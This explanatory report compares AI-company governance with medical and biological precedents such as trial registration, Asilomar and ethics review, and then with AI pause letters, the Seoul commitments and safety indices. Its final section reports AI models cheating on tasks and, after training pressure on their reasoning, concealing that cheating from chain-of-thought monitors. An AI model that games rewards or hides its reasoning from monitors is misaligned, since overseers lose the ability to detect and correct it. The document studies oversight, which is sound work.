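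But registered trials didn't always have useful records. Companies left the primary outcome blank in 24% of their new entries, although recording it would stop them from switching outcomes later. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of its 224 new trials, and Novartis for 8 of its 239. Novartis accounted for more than a third of the blanks. Merck used vague terms instead of drug names in 91% of its records in May, but had fixed nearly all of them by October.

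In some places, registrations also fell after the initial rush. According to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, registrations in a Japanese registry peaked at the journals' deadline and then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years. Some decline was inevitable because the deadline had forced researchers to register a backlog of older trials all at once.

*Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that the registered share of published randomised trials rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. Almost half were therefore still unregistered ten years after the rule. Many journals hadn't adopted it, and even leading journals published some unregistered trials. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study in which 28% of the trials in ten top medical journals had no registration.

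### Fewer successes among heart trials

If registration stops researchers from choosing their best result afterwards, fewer published trials should report a benefit. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines this in 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered all 25 of the later trials before publication, and none of the earlier 30.

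Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other heart-related measure. Without a declared primary outcome, the researchers could have presented that benefit as their main result, and the success rate might have stayed close to half.

Kaplan and Irvin consider several other explanations for the fall in the success rate. About 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo, so the later trials didn't face tougher comparisons. Drug companies had contributed to nearly all the later trials, but that should have produced more positive results. Failure to publish negative trials would also have raised the success rate. Better routine care is harder to rule out, because a new drug has less to add when patients are already doing well. Another possible explanation is that the funder had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin say that a small before-and-after comparison can't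 show that registration caused the fall.

The dates in the study's tables are a further reason for caution. Of the 25 later trials, 13 appeared before 2005 and 12 from 2005 onwards, and only one in each group found a benefit, so the fall in positive results came before the journals' rule took effect. Eighteen of the 25 had also received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so nobody could have registered them there at the planning stage. Registration may still have discouraged researchers from changing the primary outcome after seeing the data, but this study is much weaker evidence for the journals' rule than the registration counts are.

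### A legal duty without fines

Publishing a disappointing result takes more effort than registering a trial and may reduce a company's sales. In 2007 Congress required the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing the main measurements. Rules clarifying which trials this covered did not take effect until 2017. Sponsors who broke them risked fines of more than $10,000 a day.

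In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked all 4,209 trials they could identify with results due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of the trials, and on time or late for 63.8%. On-time reporting hadn't improved for over a year. Companies did better than universities, and the government's own trials did worst, with 31.4% on time. Sponsors that ran many trials were far more likely to comply, perhaps because they could afford staff to handle the paperwork.

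More trial results are available now. In spring 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, estimated that 29.6% of trials highly likely to be covered by the reporting requirement had no results. It sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to over 2,200 companies and researchers. An independent tracker puts the missing share at 21.5%, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial*. Both figures are lower than the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found missing in 2019, though the methods differ. Results still come late, even for successful drugs. Kaplan's *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (2026) found that the average delay for studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 exceeded the one-year limit.

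The FDA has hardly used its powers. By July 2026, its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021 and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported that two more companies received letters in October. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* gives a maximum fine of $14,724 a day, so a trial one year overdue could in theory cost its sponsor about $5.4 million. But when campaigners petitioned for fines, the agency refused and cited its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. TranspariMED, a campaign group, blames the way Congress wrote the law, because officials have to search each trial's files to establish whether the duty applies.

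Even so, the clearer rules probably helped. DeVito and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which sponsors had posted results on time for 13.4% of the trials that seemed highly likely to be covered by the law. In 2019, the figure was 40.9%. The earlier study also counted some trials that the law didn't cover, so the real improvement may have been smaller.

Sponsors complied much better when they were seeking approval for a drug and so had a strong reason to satisfy the regulator. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials behind approved psychiatric and neurological drugs. Sponsors had posted results for all 41 trials that the 2007 law covered, usually within a month of the drug's approval, but for only 10 of the 101 it didn't cover. Before the law, 17 of the 29 trials without a positive result had gone unpublished or been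 published with a misleading interpretation. Afterwards this was true of only one of six such trials, which is a very small sample.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA, and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international meeting could assess the danger. Time's *DOOMSDAY* says the ban covered work with animal tumour viruses and work that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

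The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium "universally observed", although many scientists had protested. That is impressive for a request with no legal force, but the pause lasted only about seven months, covered a narrow set of experiments, and applied to a technique that few laboratories had mastered. Nobody inspected those laboratories, so the claim rests largely on the absence of known violations.

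Biologists also had a selfish reason to comply. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg recalling later that scientists "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". They much preferred a short pause that they controlled to a long one imposed by Congress.

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the general pause with precautions that depended on the experiment. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, their two main principles were that researchers should plan containment as part of the experiment and that its strength should match the estimated risk. The most worrying work required sealed laboratories, while the least worrying required ordinary good laboratory practice. AI companies now similarly tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, but the biologists wrote one set of levels for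 everyone.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976 and required its grant recipients to follow them. Compliance was good but not perfect when a valuable prize was at stake. In 1977 *Science* reported that a University of California, San Francisco team racing to copy the insulin gene had used a piece of bacterial DNA before NIH had certified it. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version. NIH loosened the guidelines in later years as scientists learned that most of the experiments were safer than they had feared.

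Private companies were a gap, because a company that took no NIH money had no grant to lose. The guidelines only influenced what such companies did, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*. The gap soon became important. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and one of the inventors helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

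In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) argues that the safety rules local governments around Boston adopted helped the biotechnology industry operate there, probably because a company can plan a laboratory more easily once it knows what the community will allow. This suggests that safety rules don't always drive companies away, though the area's universities would have attracted biotechnology firms in any case.

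### Ethics review after Tuskegee

From 1932 the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the untreated disease developed. Officials deceived the men about their illness and withheld treatment even after penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, complained internally in the 1960s. In 1969 a government panel of doctors recommended continuing the study. It ended only after the Associated Press reported on it in July 1972, using information from Buxtun.

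The panel's decision shows that expert review can fail to stop a harmful study. The experts let the study continue without hearing from the men it was harming.

Two years after the story broke, Congress passed the National Research Act, which required institutions applying for federal health grants for research on people to have an institutional review board, a committee that examines each study before it begins. Boards check whether the risks are reasonable and whether participants will give informed consent. A common set of rules has covered most federally funded research since 1991, and the FDA separately requires review of trials that companies use to seek approval for their products. Many universities also require researchers to take ethics courses, but a study needs the board's approval to start.

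These rules made review routine, but it is much harder to say whether they reduced harm. A study that hid a diagnosis and withheld a cure would be very unlikely to get approval today, but the scandal also changed what doctors, journalists and courts would tolerate. The Public Health Service had required some review of the research it funded since 1966, so there is no clear starting point for a before-and-after comparison. There is also no reliable count of people injured by research before 1974, and hardly any comparable institutions operated outside the rules.

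Researchers have done little to fill this gap. Abbott and Grady's 2011 review of 43 studies of American boards found plenty on how boards work and how much their decisions vary, but little on whether participants were safer. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, was still urging health agencies to find ways to measure the boards' effectiveness.

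Approval also can't guarantee that a trial will be run as planned. Jesse Gelsinger, 18, died in 1999 in a gene therapy trial that a review board had approved. The FDA later found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients and had treated Gelsinger even though he didn't meet the trial's entry criteria. A board that reads only the plan would have missed both problems.

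The system doesn't cover private companies that take no federal money and don't need the FDA's approval. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether this would change the emotions they expressed. Cornell researchers had helped design the experiment, but the university's review board decided that it didn't need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

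### Would the same levers work on AI developers?

Medical journals had power over researchers because a scientist without publications struggles to get a job or a promotion, and NIH had power because it paid for the work. Frontier developers depend on neither, since they get their money from investors and customers and can publish system cards on their own websites. A conference can still influence individual researchers who want publications, but a company that dislikes the conference's conditions can tell them not to submit.

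Requiring permission to sell is probably a better model. Drug companies reported their results reliably when they were seeking approval, and an AI developer that needed approval would have a similar reason to cooperate. Governments could also attach conditions to other things developers need, such as public contracts or permits for data centres. But a rule that applies only to sales would not cover models a company uses internally, much as federal research rules did not cover Facebook's experiment.

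Outsiders can also see clinical trials much more easily than AI tests. A large trial involves hospitals, hundreds of patients and usually several ethics boards, so it is hard to keep secret. Once it is in a public registry, campaigners can work out which results are overdue. No equivalent registry lists the models that companies have trained or the dangerous-capability tests they have run. If a developer runs a biology test in ten ways and publishes only the most reassuring result, a reader of the system card can't tell that the other nine exist.

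Registration could help with this. Before testing a model, a developer would give an outside body a dated plan listing its tests, how it would run them, and which results would count as dangerous. The outside body could keep the plan confidential until release, then check it against the system card. This would cost little. Every item should probably be compulsory, because in the 2005 records several drug companies left the most important item blank. Registration still wouldn't reveal tests that a developer never registered, so the outside body would also need some access to the developer's logs.

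Secrecy is a bigger danger when there are strong reasons to cheat. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares Asilomar with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that came into force a month after the meeting. The treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after joining it.

AI looks easier to regulate than biomedical research only because it involves fewer organisations. By October 2005, 1,969 organisations and individuals were registering trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, and the FDA still struggles to establish which trials the reporting law covers. A regulator could read every document from a dozen frontier developers. Those developers are also large and experienced, like the organisations that complied best with the reporting law. But a few rich competitors may be harder to restrain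 than a scientific community in which everyone depends on the same funders and journals. A seven-month delay put few biologists out of business, whereas Anthropic's chief executive called a six-week delay to one training run very substantial.

Speed is the hardest difference to deal with. A trial of a heart drug can guide doctors for decades, so results that arrive two months late are still worth having. AI companies replace their models within months. METR's review of the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 came out after the model went on sale, and a one-year deadline like the one for trials would often produce a report on a model that few people still used. An AI law that took ten years to clarify, as the 2007 law did, would come too late to be useful. A developer should therefore have to report its results before it releases a model or starts using it widely inside the company, while the evidence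 can still change the decision.

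## Open letters, public scores and agreements among rival companies

An AI company that holds back a model on its own may lose customers, investors and staff to a rival that doesn't. Biologists hardly faced this risk when they paused their recombinant DNA experiments. People who write open letters or organise joint promises want several companies to accept the risk together. People who publish rankings try to offset some of the losses by giving companies that hold back a better reputation.

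### Why no company wants to go first

Suppose two companies are about to launch similar models, and each must decide whether to spend an extra month testing. The table gives invented scores for how well each company does, with company A's score first.

| | B tests for another month | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests for another month** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A launches now** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

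Both companies do better if both test (3 points each) than if both launch (1 point each). But if B tests, A gets 5 points by launching and 3 by testing, and if B launches, A gets 1 point by launching and 0 by testing. B faces the same choice, so both launch. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test won't help unless there is a penalty for breaking it. A regulator could impose a fine, and any fine worth more than 2 points would make testing the better choice whatever the rival did.

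Companies can sometimes keep an agreement without a regulator because they will compete again. If A launches early and B responds by never waiting again, A gains 2 points now and loses 2 at every later launch. A then benefits from cheating only if it expects fewer than one more launch like this. But if B has only a one-in-four chance of finding out, A has to expect at least four more launches for keeping the agreement to be worthwhile. A company that thinks the next model will decide the whole race has almost no reason to wait.

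The problem is easier when a safety measure also helps the company that adopts it. Suppose the extra month of testing usually catches embarrassing faults, so launching early while the rival tests is worth only 2 points instead of 5. Each company now prefers to test if it expects the other will too. A public promise may be enough, because the companies only need to reassure each other that they will test.

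### The letter asking for a pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and for governments to impose one if the companies wouldn't agree. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

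No major developer announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and in December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Musk had incorporated xAI about two weeks before the letter came out, and he announced it that July.

OpenAI is probably not an exception, even though Altman said in April that it wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. He criticised the letter for lacking technical detail, and OpenAI had only just launched GPT-4, so it had probably planned the gap anyway. Someone who only checked whether OpenAI trained GPT-5 in those six months could wrongly credit the letter.

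The letter may have had more influence on governments. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act responded with their own letter. They shared some of its concerns and called for a world summit on powerful AI. Britain hosted an AI safety summit that November, and the Seoul summit followed six months later. But ChatGPT had already given politicians good reason to focus on AI, and the EU had been working on its AI law since 2021. The letter probably made it easier for officials to discuss drastic measures, but it is hard to say whether any summit or law depended on it. The best evidence would be government papers from spring 2023, which might show whether officials cited the letter when proposing a summit.

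### The Seoul commitments

The 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 made much more specific promises. Each would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it would keep its models below them, and publish all this in a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the extreme case, a company that couldn't keep a model's risk below its thresholds would not develop or release the model at all, so all 16 made a kind of pause commitment.

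| When the company published a framework | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Between the two summits | Naver |
| In February 2025, the month of the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft |
| Late | xAI |
| Not among the twelve companies Stelling and colleagues counted | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |

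The other two of the twelve, Magic and Nvidia, joined the commitments after the summit. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish it until August.

Five companies published their frameworks in the month of the deadline, which is fairly good evidence that the promise affected the timing. Medical researchers also rushed to register trials just before the journals' deadline. But the EU was drafting its code of practice at the time, so some of these companies might have written a framework within a year or so even without the Seoul summit.

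Companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recommended that Mistral and Z.ai publish full frameworks. It recommended the same to Alibaba and DeepSeek, which were not original signatories. All three Chinese companies in the index therefore lacked a full framework, whether or not they had signed in Seoul. This suggests that pressure from a company's government and customers may matter more than its signature.

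### Google's late report

Even companies that met the Seoul deadline disagreed with critics about what they had promised. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises the company had made to the White House and in Seoul. In April, Google published a short model card, which an AI governance expert called meagre. In the 9 May version, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said a detailed report would follow once the 2.5 models were generally available. It published that report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), on 17 June, about twelve weeks after the launch.

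In the Seoul text, companies promised to report publicly on what their models could do and where they fell short, but they set no date, so Google could argue that it had kept the promise once the report appeared. Its critics had the better argument about the purpose of reporting, because people had used the model for weeks before they could read the full report.

Other companies had similar disputes that spring. Fortune reported that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it didn't consider the model a frontier model, and that experts criticised Meta's model card for Llama 4. When a promise depends on words like "frontier" and "release", someone other than the company needs to define them.

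Google was quicker with its next major model. It published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in November, the same month it launched the model. The criticism may have helped, but Google had also signed the EU's code by then, and California's law was about to take effect.

### Asking companies to disclose more

A ranking doesn't require companies to promise anything. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, such as the data and computing power that went into a model and how people use it. The researchers hope the scores will encourage companies to share more, and they contact each company before publishing its score.

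| Edition | Companies | Average score | Main source of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports the companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | Reports from seven companies; the researchers' own searches for the other six |

In the second edition, the researchers asked companies for reports and let them include information they had never published. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Without those disclosures, the 2024 average would have been only about 41, so most of the improvement came from companies answering the researchers' questions. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer got about half their points from new information.

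Some of these answers were easy to give, such as when several companies clarified that they hadn't paid people to create training data or explained how they enforced their usage rules. Others revealed how much computing power they had used for training, which could be useful to competitors. These disclosures didn't make any model safer by themselves, but they gave outsiders more to check.

The improvement didn't last. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. The researchers had replaced many of the indicators, so a lower score could reflect a harder test. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although its score of 66 that year was still far above the 25 it got in 2023.

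All five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 index finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid the bottom of the table but gain little from reaching the top. The three highest scorers, led by IBM with 95, sell mainly to businesses, which can demand documentation before they sign a contract. That pressure probably influences a company more than its rank does.

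The researchers could measure the effect of asking with fairly little work. For each company, they could randomly choose half of the missing disclosures and request only those. If companies later published more of the requested items than of the others, the request would be the likely reason. Experiments on companies usually have too few of them to compare, but this one would compare disclosures, and every company in the 2025 index except IBM lacks dozens of those.

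### Grading companies on safety

The AI Safety Index covers much more than disclosure. Seven experts grade companies on 37 indicators, including their risk assessments, governance and plans for controlling very advanced AI. The institute that publishes the index says it wants to create reputational pressure to offset commercial incentives.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score (A = 4.0) |
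|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. The reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet Anthropic's overall grade was the same before and after it dropped its general pause commitment. Its other work may have offset the change, but the overall grade alone showed no penalty for abandoning the company's most demanding promise.

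Participation in the institute's survey is a small sign that companies care about the grades. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest at first. Five of eight companies took part in the winter 2025 edition (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*), and five of nine did in summer 2026. Tegmark also said the survey was affecting discussions inside companies, but he has an interest in thinking so, and answering a survey is much easier than changing a launch.

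Critics can reasonably question the panel. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and Axios notes that several reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Russell, signed the 2023 pause letter. The reviewers also choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Publishing the grades without names would let readers see how much the reviewers disagreed.

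Mistral objected that the index penalises open models. Businesses that download its models can add safeguards suited to their needs, and outside researchers can examine the models directly. The objection is fair on safeguards, which a developer of open models can't fully control, but it doesn't explain why Mistral couldn't publish a full safety framework. Mistral also ranked in the bottom three of the 2025 transparency index, where developers of open models generally did better than others, so the panel's views can't be the only reason for its poor grade.

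### Leaving a model's written reasoning alone

Rival companies have found it easier to agree on a narrow technical norm, which is to avoid training a model to make its reasoning look acceptable. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model that is going to cheat on a task often writes its plan there, and an automated monitor can catch it. But if developers during training penalise reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

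In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other organisations made the case for monitoring models' written reasoning in a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They wrote as individuals and didn't commit their employers to anything. They give two reasons why monitoring can work. Models need written reasoning as working memory for sufficiently hard tasks, and they often write down their thoughts even when they don't need to, though this tendency is easier to lose.

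The paper recommends that developers measure how well monitors can understand a model's reasoning, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. It does not recommend a ban on training the reasoning. A developer might reasonably accept such training if it greatly improved a model's behaviour and made monitoring only slightly worse. The paper also makes no recommendation on showing the reasoning to users, because a company that did so might train the model to avoid embarrassing remarks.

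Some companies have adopted much of this thinking. According to Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI treats the ability to monitor its models as a core part of its safety cases, which are its arguments that a model is safe enough. Google says it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and Dragan and Popa (2026) use an accident to explain why in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

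Google accidentally applied a penalty for cheating to the model's reasoning as well, in a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

| During the accidental run | Change |
|---|---|
| Words associated with cheating in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the answers associated with cheating | Up 26% |
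| Share of cheating that the model didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the model cheated 100 times at the start, and cheating rose in line with the features in its answers, it would have cheated about 126 times by the end but mentioned it only about 80 times, down from 89. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a similar run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about equally often throughout, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Google could have kept this quiet, but publishing it gave other developers a practical reason to follow the norm.

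Anthropic has accidentally broken the norm more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models, one of which had already had a separate, much smaller exposure. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, estimates that a few hours of work could have caught the larger error in the earlier models, and that a couple of weeks would have been enough to build a fairly reliable check.

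Checking 100 random episodes would almost certainly have caught an error that affected 8% of episodes, since the chance of missing it is about one in 4,000 (0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002). The same check would probably have missed the smaller exposure, which affected fewer than one sample in 10,000. Developers therefore also need software that tests whether changing the reasoning changes the model's reward.

Redwood credits OpenAI with apparently avoiding such mistakes, partly because of what it has heard about the company's efforts. It also notes that Anthropic relied little on written reasoning in its risk report, so protecting that reasoning wasn't a top priority. This fits the payoff table. Following the norm has little downside and helps a company understand its own models, even if its rivals ignore it. OpenAI had more to lose from a breach and seems to have taken more care. Anthropic had no obvious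 competitive reason to break the norm, so a routine check, with someone responsible for running it, might have helped more than a fine.

The norm gets harder to keep when a better model requires giving up some written reasoning. In September 2026, safety researchers said that OpenAI's Astra reasoned less in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). In the 2025 paper he co-wrote, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked developers to report such changes. According to a report carried in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), Astra would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down.

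A company could use such a technique without penalising a model's reasoning, so it could follow the norm while the model's written reasoning revealed less to monitors. In November, Pachocki and his colleagues published evidence that some changes in model design improve unwritten reasoning, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. OpenAI was at least reporting the problem, but a company that gives up a more capable design to preserve written reasoning may fall behind one that doesn't, so companies would again face the prisoner's dilemma.

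Joint promises have led many developers to publish safety frameworks, and direct requests from researchers have led companies to disclose more. Both work best when the action is specific, outsiders can check it, and it either puts little burden on the company or benefits it. There is no public evidence that an open letter, a ranking or a promise among rivals has delayed a frontier model. When these measures fail, companies still sign and answer surveys, but they publish their reports after the launch and add exceptions to their pledges to pause, and accidental breaches recur because nobody is responsible for checking.
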